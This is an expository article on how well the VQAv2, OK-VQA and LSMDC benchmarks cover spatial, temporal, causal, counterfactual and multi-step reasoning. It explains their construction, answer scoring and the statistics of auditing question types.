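# Coverage gaps in VQAv2, OK-VQA and LSMDC, and what they mean for measuring multimodal reasoning

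## The three datasets and how answers are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image or a video clip. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the open-ended version, in which a system takes a picture and a freely worded question and answers in ordinary language. The later *From Image to Language* (Ishmam, Shovon and colleagues, 2023) defines VQA over any visual input, including video. A VQA dataset is a collection of such questions, each with its picture or clip and at least one reference answer that counts as correct. Researchers train a model on one part of the dataset and score its answers on another.

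VQAv2, OK-VQA and LSMDC are older datasets, and scores on them are often cited as evidence that a model can reason about what it sees. Most systems now tested on them are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text or a match score. VQAv2 contains everyday questions about photographs, such as "What color is the train?" OK-VQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, such as "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" LSMDC contains film clips with written descriptions, and in its question-answering version the model fills in the missing word in a sentence like "She ____ her head." How much a score on any of them shows about reasoning depends on what the questions require and how the answers are scored.

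### VQAv2

The photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of scenes with several objects in each. For the first version of the dataset, Agrawal and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write three questions for each of 204,721 photographs. In an earlier pilot, they had asked workers to stump a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and the robot version produced the most varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could already name and locate objects and recognise scenes, poses, expressions and colours. Workers had to write a question that would stump this robot but that any person could easily answer while looking at the picture. They were also shown the questions other workers had already written for that picture so that they wouldn't repeat them.

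The instructions to the workers who wrote VQAv2's questions encouraged hard questions but didn't specify any kind of reasoning. One question in the dataset is "How many zebras are there?" Nobody set quotas, so the mix of reasoning in VQAv2 depends on which questions occurred to the workers.

Ten other workers then answered each question, with a brief phrase and no opinions. Nearly 90% of the answers are a single word.

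The second version, VQAv2, was made because models did well on the first by guessing from the wording of the question. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) addressed this by pairing similar pictures. For each photograph, they found the 24 others whose internal representations in an image-recognition network were closest to its own. A worker saw those 24 pictures with the original question and its answer, and had to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. ("What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture.) Ten new workers then answered the question for the new picture. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong.

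The pairing is incomplete because the workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. Often the object was too small to turn up in the neighbours, or the alternative answer was rare, as with a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of the pairs, the new workers' most common answer was the same as the old one. Even so, answers within each question type became much more varied. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread, rose by 56% on average.

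The VQA training set grew from 248,349 questions in the first version to 443,757 in the second, according to the release notes on GitHub. The added items pair old questions with new pictures, which made answers harder to guess but added no new kinds of question. The VQA project's home page lists 1,105,904 questions and just over 11 million answers for the whole of VQAv2.

VQAv2 labels each answer as yes/no, number or other. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one VQAv2 test portion, 38.36% of questions have yes/no answers, 12.31% have number answers and 49.33% have other answers. Agrawal and colleagues had reported almost identical shares for the first version of the dataset, 38.37% yes/no and 12.31% number, as expected if most of the questions were the same.

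These labels describe the form of the answer and give little information about the inference behind it. "Is that a bird in the sky?" and "Are these boats too tall to fit under the bridge?" are both yes/no questions from the dataset, but the first requires only recognition, while the second requires comparing the height of the boats with the height of the bridge.

### VQA accuracy

Ten people often give several different answers to one question, and more than one may be right. Agrawal and colleagues therefore score an answer by how many of the ten workers gave it:

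accuracy = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer gets full credit if three or more workers gave it and no credit if nobody did. The dataset score is the average over all questions.

A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, shows how this plays out for "What color is the train?" Five workers answered "red", four answered "red and yellow", and one answered "red yellow and blue". The formula gives these results:

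- "red": min(5/3, 1) = 1
- "red and yellow": min(4/3, 1) = 1
- "red yellow and blue": min(1/3, 1) = 0.33
- "yellow": min(0/3, 1) = 0

Two different answers earn full marks here, and the most complete description of the train earns a third.

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official script computes the score against every set of nine workers out of the ten and averages the results. A worker's own answer can only be compared with the other nine, so this method scores machines the same way as people. If one worker gave an answer, nine of the ten sets include that worker and yield 1/3, and the remaining set yields 0, for an average of 0.3. The average is 0.6 for two workers, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. The rule is usually shortened to "full credit at three", but the script requires four.

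Before matching, the script lowercases the text, converts number words to digits, strips articles and most punctuation, and restores missing apostrophes. The strings must then be identical to match. A model that replies "The train is red and yellow" scores zero on the question above, although four workers would agree with it. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) argue that exact matching underestimates models that write free text, but note that it was still the main automatic measure eight years after the task began.

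A score of 100% is not a realistic ceiling either. On the first version of VQA, people who saw the picture scored 83.30% overall, with 95.77% on yes/no questions and 72.67% on "other" questions. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that part of the gap between these two question types comes from exact matching, which does not allow for synonyms or plurals.

### OK-VQA

In *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) criticised datasets like VQAv2 because most of the questions were about counts, colours and the names of objects, and needed little knowledge of the world. They wanted questions that required knowledge from outside the picture. To answer the example above, a person has to recognise the stuffed animal as a teddy bear and know that the toy was named after Theodore Roosevelt.

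Like VQAv2, OK-VQA uses COCO photographs and asked workers to write questions that would fool a smart robot, but it told them not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. Many of the 86,700 questions still involved simple counting, didn't need the picture, or made no sense. Filtering by hand left 34,921. The researchers then kept at most five questions with the same most common answer, because snowy pictures kept producing "What season is it?" with the answer "winter". They also dropped questions on which no two workers agreed. That left 14,055 questions, about 1% of the size of VQAv2.

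Five workers sorted each question into one of ten knowledge categories. The narrower ones are transport; sport; food; weather; and companies and their products. The broader ones are everyday life; plants and animals; science and technology; objects, materials and clothes; and history, geography, language and culture.

Questions with no clear winning category went into "Other". The categories record a question's subject matter, so a cooking question gets the same label whether it needs one remembered fact or a chain of several.

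OK-VQA is scored with VQA accuracy, but it has only five answers per question, so each counts twice. Under the simple formula, a model's answer scores min(2/3, 1) = 0.67 if it matches one worker's and gets full credit if it matches two. Marino and colleagues also reduce answers to their word stems, so that a model doesn't lose credit for a different plural or verb ending. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, later released version 1.1, with better stemming and the same questions and pictures. Small differences between scores on the two versions may therefore come from the answer key.

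### LSMDC

The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC) draws on audio description, the spoken track that tells blind and partially sighted audiences what is happening on screen. In *Movie Description*, Rohrbach, Torabi and colleagues (2016) transcribed these tracks, aligned them with the films, and added sentences from film scripts. The dataset has 118,114 sentences, each paired with a clip, from 202 films. They found the audio descriptions more visual than the scripts, which set out what should happen in a scene before filming.

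LSMDC is a collection of descriptions, and question answering is only one of its uses. The survey *Video Description* (2018) lists three main tasks in the contest built on the data: describing a clip, matching clips with sentences, and filling in a blank. A score "on LSMDC" may refer to any of them. The survey also notes that sentences and clips are sometimes misaligned, with the text naming an object that appears just before or after the clip.

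The missing-word version comes from Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data*. They wanted a test that was simple to score, because the automatic measures for whole descriptions agree poorly with human judgement when there are few reference sentences to compare with. Their procedure is mechanical:

1. A program tags every word in a description with its part of speech.
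2. It keeps nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as candidates for the blank, and drops those on a hand-made list of exclusions.
3. It keeps only words that occur at least 50 times in the training data.
4. Each remaining word yields one item, consisting of the clip, the sentence with that word removed, and the word itself as the answer.

This gives 348,998 items, about three per sentence, on clips that average just under five seconds. The score is the share of blanks that a model fills with the exact reference word. "Shakes", "nods" and "lowers" all fit "She ____ her head", so a model needs the clip to choose between them. Each blank has only one reference word, so a model that writes "bows" where the describer wrote "lowers" gets no credit. No person wrote the questions here either, and prepositions and conjunctions, such as "under" and "because", are never blanked out.

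The sizes below are numbers of questions or blanks. Those for VQAv2 come from the VQA project's download page.

| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | LSMDC, missing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual input | Photographs | Photographs | Film clips |
| Training | 443,757 | 9,009 | 296,960 |
| Validation | 214,354 | none | 21,689 |
| Test | 447,793 | 5,046 | 30,349 |
| Reference answers for each | 10 | 5 | 1 |

### Reasoning types and coverage

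A question type is a group of questions defined by their wording or by what they are about, such as "how many" questions. A reasoning type is the kind of inference that an answer needs. Five matter most for claims about vision-language models:

- Spatial reasoning works out where things are in relation to each other or to the viewer. "What is just under the tree?" is an example from Agrawal and colleagues.
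- Temporal reasoning concerns the order, timing or duration of events: "What did the man put down before he opened the door?"
- Causal reasoning connects something with what brought it about or what it leads to: "Why is the floor wet?"
- Counterfactual reasoning concerns what would be the case if something were different: "Would the shelf stay up if someone removed the left bracket?"
- Multi-step reasoning chains two or more inferences, each of which is called a hop. The teddy bear question has two hops, from the picture to the toy and from the toy to the president.

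The boundaries between question types are loose. "What did the man on the left pick up first?" is both spatial and temporal. One VQA question is whether a man would be likely to get mugged if he walked down a dark alleyway. This could be counterfactual or just a guess about the future, depending on how strictly one reads the definition. A photograph also limits what a temporal question can test, because the viewer has to infer what came before and after from a single moment.

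Coverage means both the share and the number of a dataset's questions that need a given type of reasoning. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports both for 920 questions drawn from A-OKVQA, the successor to OK-VQA. Of these, 170 are spatial (18.5%) and 21 are temporal (2.3%). The share determines how much a type can affect the overall score, while the number affects how reliable a separate score for that type is. With only 21 temporal questions, one answer changes the temporal score by almost five percentage points. The breakdown has no causal or counterfactual category, so any such questions are counted under other types, and readers cannot tell how many there are.

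A gap in coverage matters because a model could get all 21 temporal questions wrong and still score 97.7% on that set. Anyone who took that score as a sign of general visual reasoning would wrongly rely on the model for temporal reasoning.

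## How question types are counted

A figure such as "2.3% temporal" comes from a coverage audit, a study that sorts a dataset's questions by type and reports how many fall into each. VQAv2, OK-VQA and LSMDC all came without labels for the kind of reasoning, so an auditor has to add them afterwards. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a list of types and define each one.
2. Assign a type to every question, or to a random sample of questions.
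3. Check some of the assignments by hand to estimate how many are wrong.
4. Report the share and number for each type, with a range for the uncertainty.

None of the studies described below publishes a range with its shares, but their sample sizes are enough to work one out.

### Choosing the list of types

The list of question types used in an audit limits what the audit can find. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering*, needed a list to test whether models can combine familiar skills with familiar objects in new ways. For example, a model that can answer questions about colours and recognise cars should be able to answer "What color is the car?" even if its training included no questions about the colours of cars.

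They labelled 400 randomly chosen VQAv2 questions by hand and merged the results with type lists from earlier work. This gave ten skills: recognising colours, other attributes, subcategories (such as the kind of car), actions and scenes; counting; common-sense knowledge; positional reasoning; reading text in the picture; and comparison. About 6% of the 400 questions needed comparison or text reading. One of the earlier lists had no type for either, so an auditor using it would have had to misclassify those questions or leave them out.

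The ten skills also have gaps, since none of them covers time, causes or counterfactuals. "Is the sun going down?" is listed as an example of common-sense knowledge, though another auditor might call it temporal. "Why don't the trees have leaves?", also from VQA, fits no obvious category except common sense. An audit that uses this list can't show how many questions are causal.

The auditor also has to decide whether a question can have several types. Whitehead and colleagues observed that most VQA questions need only one skill, so a single label loses little there. If a question is both spatial and temporal, the auditor can give it two labels, but then the shares can add up to more than 100%. Otherwise the auditor needs a rule for choosing one label, and that rule affects the shares of both types.

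### Five ways to assign a type

The easiest method is to sort questions by their opening words. Agrawal and colleagues did this for the first version of VQA, using the first one or two words. "How many" questions made up 10.28% of the dataset and "why" questions 1.20%. The 21 openings in their breakdown cover about 83% of the questions. Anyone can repeat the count, and it has no sampling error if it covers every question.

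Opening words identify counting questions well, because English usually puts "how many" at the start, but they identify most kinds of reasoning poorly. Whitehead and colleagues point out that "Is the dog waiting?" requires recognising an action and "Is the sky blue?" requires recognising a colour, but both are "is the" questions. "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" would also be counted as an "is the" question, even though it requires spatial reasoning.

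A keyword search looks for listed words anywhere in the text, so it can find "left of" in the middle of a question. It needs little enough compute to run on billions of items, but it can miscount because words have several meanings and people can express the same idea without the listed words.

Hand labelling avoids both problems, because a person can read the whole question and look at the picture. It is slow, so auditors usually label a sample, and the sample size limits the precision of the result. The standard approximation for a 95% range is:

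share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / number of items)

For the 6% of questions that needed comparison or text reading, this gives a margin of ±2.3 points, or a range of about 3.7% to 8.3%. The true share in VQAv2 could therefore be more than twice as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. Whitehead and colleagues used their sample to build the list, rather than to estimate all the shares. They then labelled the rest of the dataset with templates such as "How many ...", checking that the answer fitted the template.

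Hudson and Manning (2019) avoided the labelling problem in *GQA* by generating the questions automatically from scene graphs, which are annotations that list the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. They used 524 question patterns to turn these annotations into questions. Each question comes with a short program that sets out the steps to the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the table, checks that it is white, moves to the apple on it, and looks up the apple's colour.

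Each question in GQA has a program that sets out its reasoning steps. The last step determines whether the question is labeled as a yes/no check, an open query, a choice between two options, a logical "and" or "or", or a comparison. A second label records what the question is about, such as an attribute or a relation between objects. The length of the program gives the number of reasoning steps, usually two or three. All 22 million questions therefore have labels without an annotator having to judge each one.

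These labels only cover the questions the generator can produce. GQA has no "why" questions, no questions about text in the picture and none that need outside knowledge. The method also can't label VQAv2, because people wrote those questions and they don't come with programs. Hudson and Manning publish shares for several kinds of question in VQAv2, but they don't explain how they sorted the questions.

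The fifth option is to have a language model label the questions. The auditor gives it the types, their definitions and perhaps a few worked examples. The model can cover a whole dataset, and a capable one should label "What caused the crash?" as causal even if nobody listed the word "caused". Its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a word list, though, and a different model or a reworded instruction may change the counts. If the model sees only the text, its labels can't account for whether the picture makes an inference necessary. Someone still has to compare a sample of its labels with careful hand labels.

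### Correcting a keyword count

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, combined a keyword search with a hand check. They suspected that people leave out what seems obvious or unimportant when they describe a picture, so that the text used to train vision-language models would contain little of certain kinds of reasoning. They searched for four kinds:

- Spatial: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"
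- Temporal: "before" and "after"
- Counting: the numbers from two to ten, as words or digits
- Negation: "not" and "n't"

The first step gives the hit share, the percentage of texts that contain at least one of the keywords. In the second step, 100 hits for each kind of reasoning in each body of text were checked by hand. A hit passed if the text involved that kind of reasoning and the picture showed it. "Jeans under $25" failed because "under" refers to a price. The share of hits that passed is the precision of the count, and multiplying the hit share by the precision gives an estimate of the true share.

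LAION-2B is a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web. Counting words appear in 8.8% of its captions, but the estimated true share is only 1.7%. This means that about 19 of the 100 captions in the hand check really counted something:

8.8% × 19/100 ≈ 1.7%

A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin around this figure. The 95% range for the precision is 19% ± 7.7 points, or about 11% to 27%. Multiplying both ends by 8.8% gives a true share of roughly 1.0% to 2.4%. Checking 400 hits and finding the same precision would narrow this to about 1.3% to 2.0%, because quadrupling the sample halves the width of the range.

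Even so, the two-step method suits rare types much better than a plain random sample. Suppose temporal reasoning occurs in 0.2% of captions. A random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one such caption on average, and 45% of samples that size would contain none. A keyword search first narrows the captions to a group where the type is more common, so people check fewer irrelevant captions by hand.

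Kamath and colleagues applied the method to LAION-2B, to crowdworkers' captions for COCO photographs, and to the training data of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of texts with a keyword, and the second is the estimated percentage that actually involve the reasoning.

| Reasoning | LAION-2B | COCO captions | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
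|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Temporal | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The correction changes the comparisons between the columns, so comparing only the first number in each cell can give the wrong result. LAION and COCO have similar shares of counting words, but COCO has about six times as much real counting. Molmo's data has the most temporal keywords, but only about one in ten is genuine, and after the correction Molmo's data falls behind LLaVA's.

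Rounding makes very small corrected numbers hard to interpret. For spatial language in LAION, a drop from 0.3% to 0.1% suggests a precision of about a third, but because both figures are rounded to one decimal place, the actual precision could be anywhere from about 14% to 60%. Publishing the number of hits that passed the check would remove this uncertainty.

The counts also depend on what is treated as a false hit. Many of the false hits in LLaVA's data used spatial words or numbers in the usual sense but described the picture wrongly, such as "left of" for something on the right. Kamath and colleagues trace these errors to GPT-4, the language model that wrote much of the text. Excluding them makes sense for training data, because a model would learn the errors, but a test question such as "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" is spatial even if the answer is no. GPT-4's mistakes are also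 a reason to check spatial labels from a language model with particular care.

These figures describe training text, mostly captions, so they don't measure the coverage of a test. Molmo's data includes VQAv2, but mixed with other sources, including a dataset of counting questions. Kamath and colleagues also test models on the same four kinds of reasoning, but those results are separate from the counts.

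In a further experiment, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. Only two captions contained temporal reasoning under the original COCO instructions, which tell writers not to describe what might have happened before or afterwards. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of reasoning, 44 captions contained it. The photographs could support temporal descriptions, but writers rarely produced them unless asked. The same may be true of VQAv2, whose question writers were not asked for any particular kind of reasoning.

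### Items that the search misses

The two-step estimate removes hits that don't belong to the type, but it doesn't add the items that the search missed. The missing quantity is recall, the share of the true items that the search found. If a search returns H hits, the number of true items among them is H × precision. The same number is also the total of true items, T, multiplied by recall. Setting the two equal gives T = H × precision / recall, and dividing by the size of the dataset gives the full correction:

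true share = hit share × precision / recall

Kamath and colleagues describe the hit share as a loose upper bound on how common a kind of reasoning is, because it includes false hits such as "right of way". It is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the search misses nothing, so they in effect assume a recall of 1. The hit share is too high if precision is lower than recall, and too low if it is higher.

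In an invented set of 1,000 questions, a search for causal questions uses the single keyword "why". Twelve questions contain the word. Ten of them are causal, and the other two ask about a sign with "why" on it. The search misses eight causal questions that begin "What caused ...". Precision is 10/12, or 83%, and recall is 10/18, or 56%. The formula gives 1.2% × 0.83 / 0.56 ≈ 1.8%, which matches the 18 causal questions in the set. The hit share of 1.2% is a third below the true share, so it isn't an upper bound.

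A keyword search can miss every counterfactual question. A search for "why" and "what caused" will not find "What would happen if someone removed the bracket?" If the keyword list for counterfactual questions also lacks this wording, the hit share and the recall are both zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, so it can't distinguish a dataset with no such questions from one with a thousand.

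Kamath and colleagues checked samples of the data for keywords they might have missed, but their spatial list still lacks "above", "below", "behind" and "next to", and their counting list lacks "a pair of" and "a dozen". They dropped "on" because on the web it mostly occurs in phrases such as "on sale" and "on demand". That makes sense for LAION, but in VQA it would miss spatial questions such as what is on the table. Agrawal and colleagues found that "in" and "on" make up a larger proportion of the spatial words in VQA's questions and answers than in captions, where "with" and "near" are more common. Auditors therefore need to check a word list's recall again when they apply it to a new dataset.

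If the search found 80% of the counting in LAION, the estimate of 1.7% should be 2.1%. If it found half, the estimate should be 3.4%. Neither rate would make counting common, so their broader claim that counting is scarce still holds. For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

The formula also applies to labels from a language model, and it shows why even an accurate labeller can miscount rare types. Suppose that 1% of questions are causal, and that a model labels 90% of them correctly but also labels 1% of all other questions as causal. The model labels about 99% of all questions correctly. However, correct labels add 0.90% to the causal share and mistakes add 0.99%, for a total of 1.89%. This is almost double the true share, and just over half of the questions labelled causal are not causal.

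### Small samples and counts of zero

In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) tested how well models cope with blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures, using 3,000 pictures and 16,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2. They broke down the question types in this subsample and concluded that the dataset lacks questions that challenge a model's counting, such as "How many" questions.

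VQAv2 does contain "How many" questions. "How many" was the second most common opening in the first version of VQA, and VQAv2 mostly reuses those questions with new pictures. At the earlier share of 10.28%, a random sample of 16,000 should contain about 1,640 of them. Whitehead and colleagues also took counting questions from VQAv2 for their experiments, using only combinations with at least 400 training questions and 200 test questions, such as counting vehicles. Ishmam and colleagues report accuracy on the "How many" questions in the subsample as 56.1% on pictures with altered brightness and 35.0% on pictures with zoom blur.

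No sampling accident could explain the absence of a type that makes up a tenth of a dataset. For a rare type, though, a count of zero may well be an accident, so it needs a range like any other count. The usual formula fails here, because a share of zero gives a range of zero width. The alternative is to ask how common a type could be and still have a 5% chance of being absent. For a sample of n items, this is the share p at which

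(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

If a random sample of 100 questions contains none of a given type, that type could still make up to about 3% of the dataset. The limit is about 0.75% for a sample of 400 and about 0.02% for a sample of 16,000. VQAv2 has roughly 1.1 million questions, so a type missing from a sample of 400 could still have around 8,000 questions in the full dataset, and a type missing from a sample of 16,000 could have about 200.

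These limits assume that the auditor draws each question independently. Ishmam and colleagues' sample has about five questions per picture, and questions about the same picture often share a subject. Such a sample contains less information than 16,000 questions about different pictures, so the true limit may be looser.

The same rule explains why recall is hard to measure for rare types. The direct method is to check items that contain none of the keywords. Suppose an auditor reads 100 LAION captions without "before" or "after" and finds no temporal reasoning. Up to 3% of such captions could still be temporal, about fifteen times the 0.2% that the search found. It would take thousands of checks to show that the search had missed only a small part of the type. A less laborious method is to write a much broader word list, check its extra hits, and count the true items that the original list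 missed. This still leaves out anything that neither list covers.

### Disagreement between people and between lists

Precision and recall treat the hand labels as correct, but people disagree about how to classify questions. Agrawal and colleagues showed each of 10,000 VQA questions to ten people and asked whether answering it required common sense. The share of questions counted as requiring common sense was 47.43% with a threshold of three yes votes and 18.14% with a threshold of six.

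They also asked for the youngest age at which a person could answer each question. The two surveys' rankings of the questions had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. The surveys were related but not interchangeable as measures of how much common sense a question needs.

An auditor can measure disagreement by having two people label the same questions separately. Whitehead and colleagues don't report the disagreement for their 400 questions, so it isn't clear how much the 6% depends on who did the labelling. The percentage of matching labels can mislead when a type is rare. Suppose two people each mark two of 100 questions as causal, with no overlap. Their labels match on 96 questions, even though they never agree that a question is causal.

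Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 2% of questions at random would agree 96.08% of the time. Kappa for the example is therefore (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02, so the labels agree no better than chance. An audit of rare types should report kappa, or the agreement on each type, alongside the overall percentage.

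Lists of question types can differ even when labellers agree with each other. *Understanding Knowledge Gaps in Visual Question Answering* (Bajaj, Maneriker and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions by "knowledge gaps", meaning missing information or abilities that could stop a system from answering. It uses eight types: attribute, direction, location, material, reasoning, sentiment, size and state. It assigns these to the GQA training questions using rules based on the labels and programs supplied with each question. One question can have several types, so "Are there any large mouse pads?" counts under both attribute and size.

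The rules gave GQA questions 256,961 attribute tags and only 4,156 reasoning tags, although most of the questions involve multi-step reasoning, judging by the step counts in GQA's own programs. Bajaj and colleagues define reasoning questions as those that need outside knowledge, and their rules assign the tag only to a few kinds of comparison, such as which of two foods is healthier. The rules tag spatial questions as direction instead. Questions about how or why something happens belong to "explanatory", a type in the wider taxonomy but not among the eight.

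A large set of questions can also have little variety. Bajaj and colleagues built new training sets from the tagged questions, and in one of them 659 reasoning questions came from 36 templates. Because hundreds of questions may test only a few dozen wordings, the number of templates is worth reporting alongside the share and number of questions.

The tagging errors that Bajaj and colleagues describe show that labels taken from existing records need checking too. "Which is healthier, the orange or the muffins?" received an attribute tag because GQA had recorded "orange" as a colour. Another question asked on which side of a jar "the large pot" stood, but its records left out "large", so rules that depend on them would miss the question's connection with size. The first error lowers precision and the second lowers recall. Bajaj and colleagues don't estimate how common either kind of error is,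 so their counts can't be corrected with the formula.

Audits of the same dataset can be just as hard to compare. Hudson and Manning put comparative questions at 1% of VQAv2, while Whitehead and colleagues put comparison and text reading together at about 6%. Both could be right if most of the 6% is text reading, but the combined figure doesn't show the split. To check, an auditor would have to label one sample of questions using both sets of question types and count how many change type.

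## Which kinds of reasoning are rare in VQAv2

VQAv2 consists mostly of questions about objects, colours, numbers and yes/no facts, according to published counts of its question types dating from 2015 to 2025. Spatial, logical and multi-step questions are small minorities, and causal questions make up about 1%. The counts use different methods, and none covers every kind of reasoning.

### What most of the questions ask

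VQAv2 mostly reuses the questions from the first version of VQA, so the breakdown by opening words that Agrawal and colleagues made in 2015 is a fair guide to it. Six openings account for 59% of the questions:

- "What is": 13.84%
- "How many": 10.28%
- "Is the": 10.16%
- "What color": 8.98%
- "Is this": 8.26%
- "Are": 7.57%

"Where" (2.90%), "why" (1.20%) and "who" (0.77%) are much less common openings. When Agrawal and colleagues asked people whether questions needed common sense, "why" questions got 74% yes votes on average, the most of any opening. "What color" questions got 13%, and the average over all questions was 31%.

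Later researchers describe the same mix of questions. Kafle and Kanan (2017) observed in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* that annotators often ask what an object is or whether it is there, and seldom ask "why" or "where" questions. They also noted that question types remained uneven in VQAv2 despite its paired images. They had written in their 2016 survey, *Visual Question Answering*, that many questions are about the presence of objects or the attributes of a scene. Ishmam and colleagues found that "what" questions were the most common in their VQAv2 subsample, followed by "is" and "are", while "why is" and "who" were much rarer.

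### Spatial, logical and multi-step questions

Hudson and Manning compared VQAv2 with their own GQA, which they built to test reasoning, in 2019:

| Kind of question | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Relational (how one thing relates to another) | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| Spatial | 8% | 22.4% |
| Logical | 6% | 19% |
| Comparative | 1% | 3% |
| Compositional (several parts combined) | 3% | 52% |

A question can belong to more than one of the five kinds, which is why the GQA column adds up to 148%. The VQAv2 column adds up to 37.5%, so at least 62.5% of VQAv2 questions belong to none of them. The true share is probably higher, because some questions are counted more than once. For example, "What is on top of the toaster?" is both relational and spatial.

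The exact shares are hard to check without Hudson and Manning's sorting rules, but a simpler measure from the same comparison is consistent with them. VQAv2 questions average 0.5 prepositions, compared with 1 in GQA. English usually needs a preposition to express a spatial relation, so a dataset with fewer spatial questions would be expected to have fewer prepositions.

The GQA column reflects design choices, not how often people ask such questions. The program that generates GQA can replace "the apple" with "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", which adds a step to the question. Hudson and Manning then discarded some of the generated questions to control how many of each type remained. The 3% for compositional questions in VQAv2 is low, but the gap with GQA's 52% would be smaller if they had kept fewer compositional questions.

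If the shares hold in VQAv2's validation set of 214,354 questions, it contains about 17,000 spatial, 6,400 compositional and 2,100 comparative questions. These are enough to score each kind separately if someone labels them.

GQA's catalogue of question functions doesn't cover "why" questions, text in pictures, outside knowledge, counting, the order of events or hypothetical situations. VQAv2 has far more counting questions and a few "why" questions. A model's scores on the two datasets therefore complement each other, but a high GQA score can't make up for the shortage of causal questions in VQAv2.

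The examples printed in a paper can give the wrong idea of how common a question type is. Hudson and Manning show 22 VQA questions beside GQA questions about the same seven pictures. Four of the 22 (18%) begin with "why", compared with about 1% in the whole dataset.

### Causal questions

*What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct count of causal questions in VQAv2. It found that 1,962 of the 214,354 validation questions, or 0.92%, involved causal reasoning about the picture, compared with about 35% in VCR, a later dataset built for common-sense reasoning.

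Weng and colleagues cite the 2015 paper that introduced VQA, but their figures are for VQAv2. The first version had 369,861 training and validation questions, 248,349 of them for training, which left 121,512 for validation. VQAv2's validation set has exactly 214,354.

They also took 4,891 "why" questions from the training set, but don't give its size. Those questions would make up 1.10% of VQAv2's 443,757 training questions or 1.97% of the first version's. Agrawal and colleagues found 1.20%, so VQAv2 is the better match here too.

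Both counts probably depend on the word "why". To build a test of causal reasoning, Weng and colleagues selected every validation question containing "why" and got 1,947 items, 15 fewer than their count of causal questions. If the counts do depend on that word, the 0.92% could be too high or too low, as with any keyword count.

The two shares, 0.92% and 1.10%, differ by more than chance would explain, because sampling error is only about ±0.04 points for the validation figure and ±0.03 for the training figure. Either the selections or the two sets of pictures differed slightly. For most purposes, the evidence supports no more precision than "about 1%".

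The scoring makes this 1% even less useful. Agrawal and colleagues report that people who could see the picture scored only 21.50% on "why" questions, compared with 86.32% on "how many" questions. Exact matching is a likely reason. For example, "it is raining", "rain" and "to stay dry" all explain why a woman is holding an umbrella, but they don't match each other. A model that reasons correctly about causes could therefore score badly on VQAv2's "why" questions.

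### Intentions, time and hypothetical situations

Hudson and Manning describe "why" questions as questions about intention, whereas Weng and colleagues treat them as causal. Some are about intention, such as "Why is the man in front of the bus?", and others are about causes, such as "Why don't the trees have leaves?" Neither group separates the two, so questions about intention make up an unknown part of the 1%, plus any that a search for "why" would miss, such as "What is he trying to do?"

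None of the audits above has a temporal category. The closest figure is for questions that begin with "what time", which made up 0.67% of the first version. Most of these are probably about a clock or the time of day, so the figure is a poor measure of how many VQAv2 questions are about what happened first, how long something took or what will happen next. A question about the order of events could also begin with almost any word.

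These audits don't count counterfactual questions either. *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) describes C-VQA, a test that adds a counterfactual condition to existing questions. A question about how many dogs are in a picture could become one about how many there would be if another dog joined them. The researchers collected more than 3,000 suitable pictures from VQAv2 and used ChatGPT to write the new questions and answers. They classed VQAv2 as a test of visual recognition.

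Researchers wrote new counterfactual questions by adding conditions to existing questions, which is weak evidence that VQAv2 had few counterfactual questions. They might have used this method even if VQAv2 had thousands, because it lets them compare a model's answers with and without the added condition.

### Negation

Negation is a useful check on the "logical" figure, though it isn't one of the five reasoning types. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), a study of yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, reported that under 0.1% of the yes/no questions in the VQA training data contained "not" or one of ten contractions such as "isn't" and "don't". This count predates VQAv2. If the same rate holds there, fewer than about 82 of the roughly 82,000 yes/no questions in the validation set contain one of these words.

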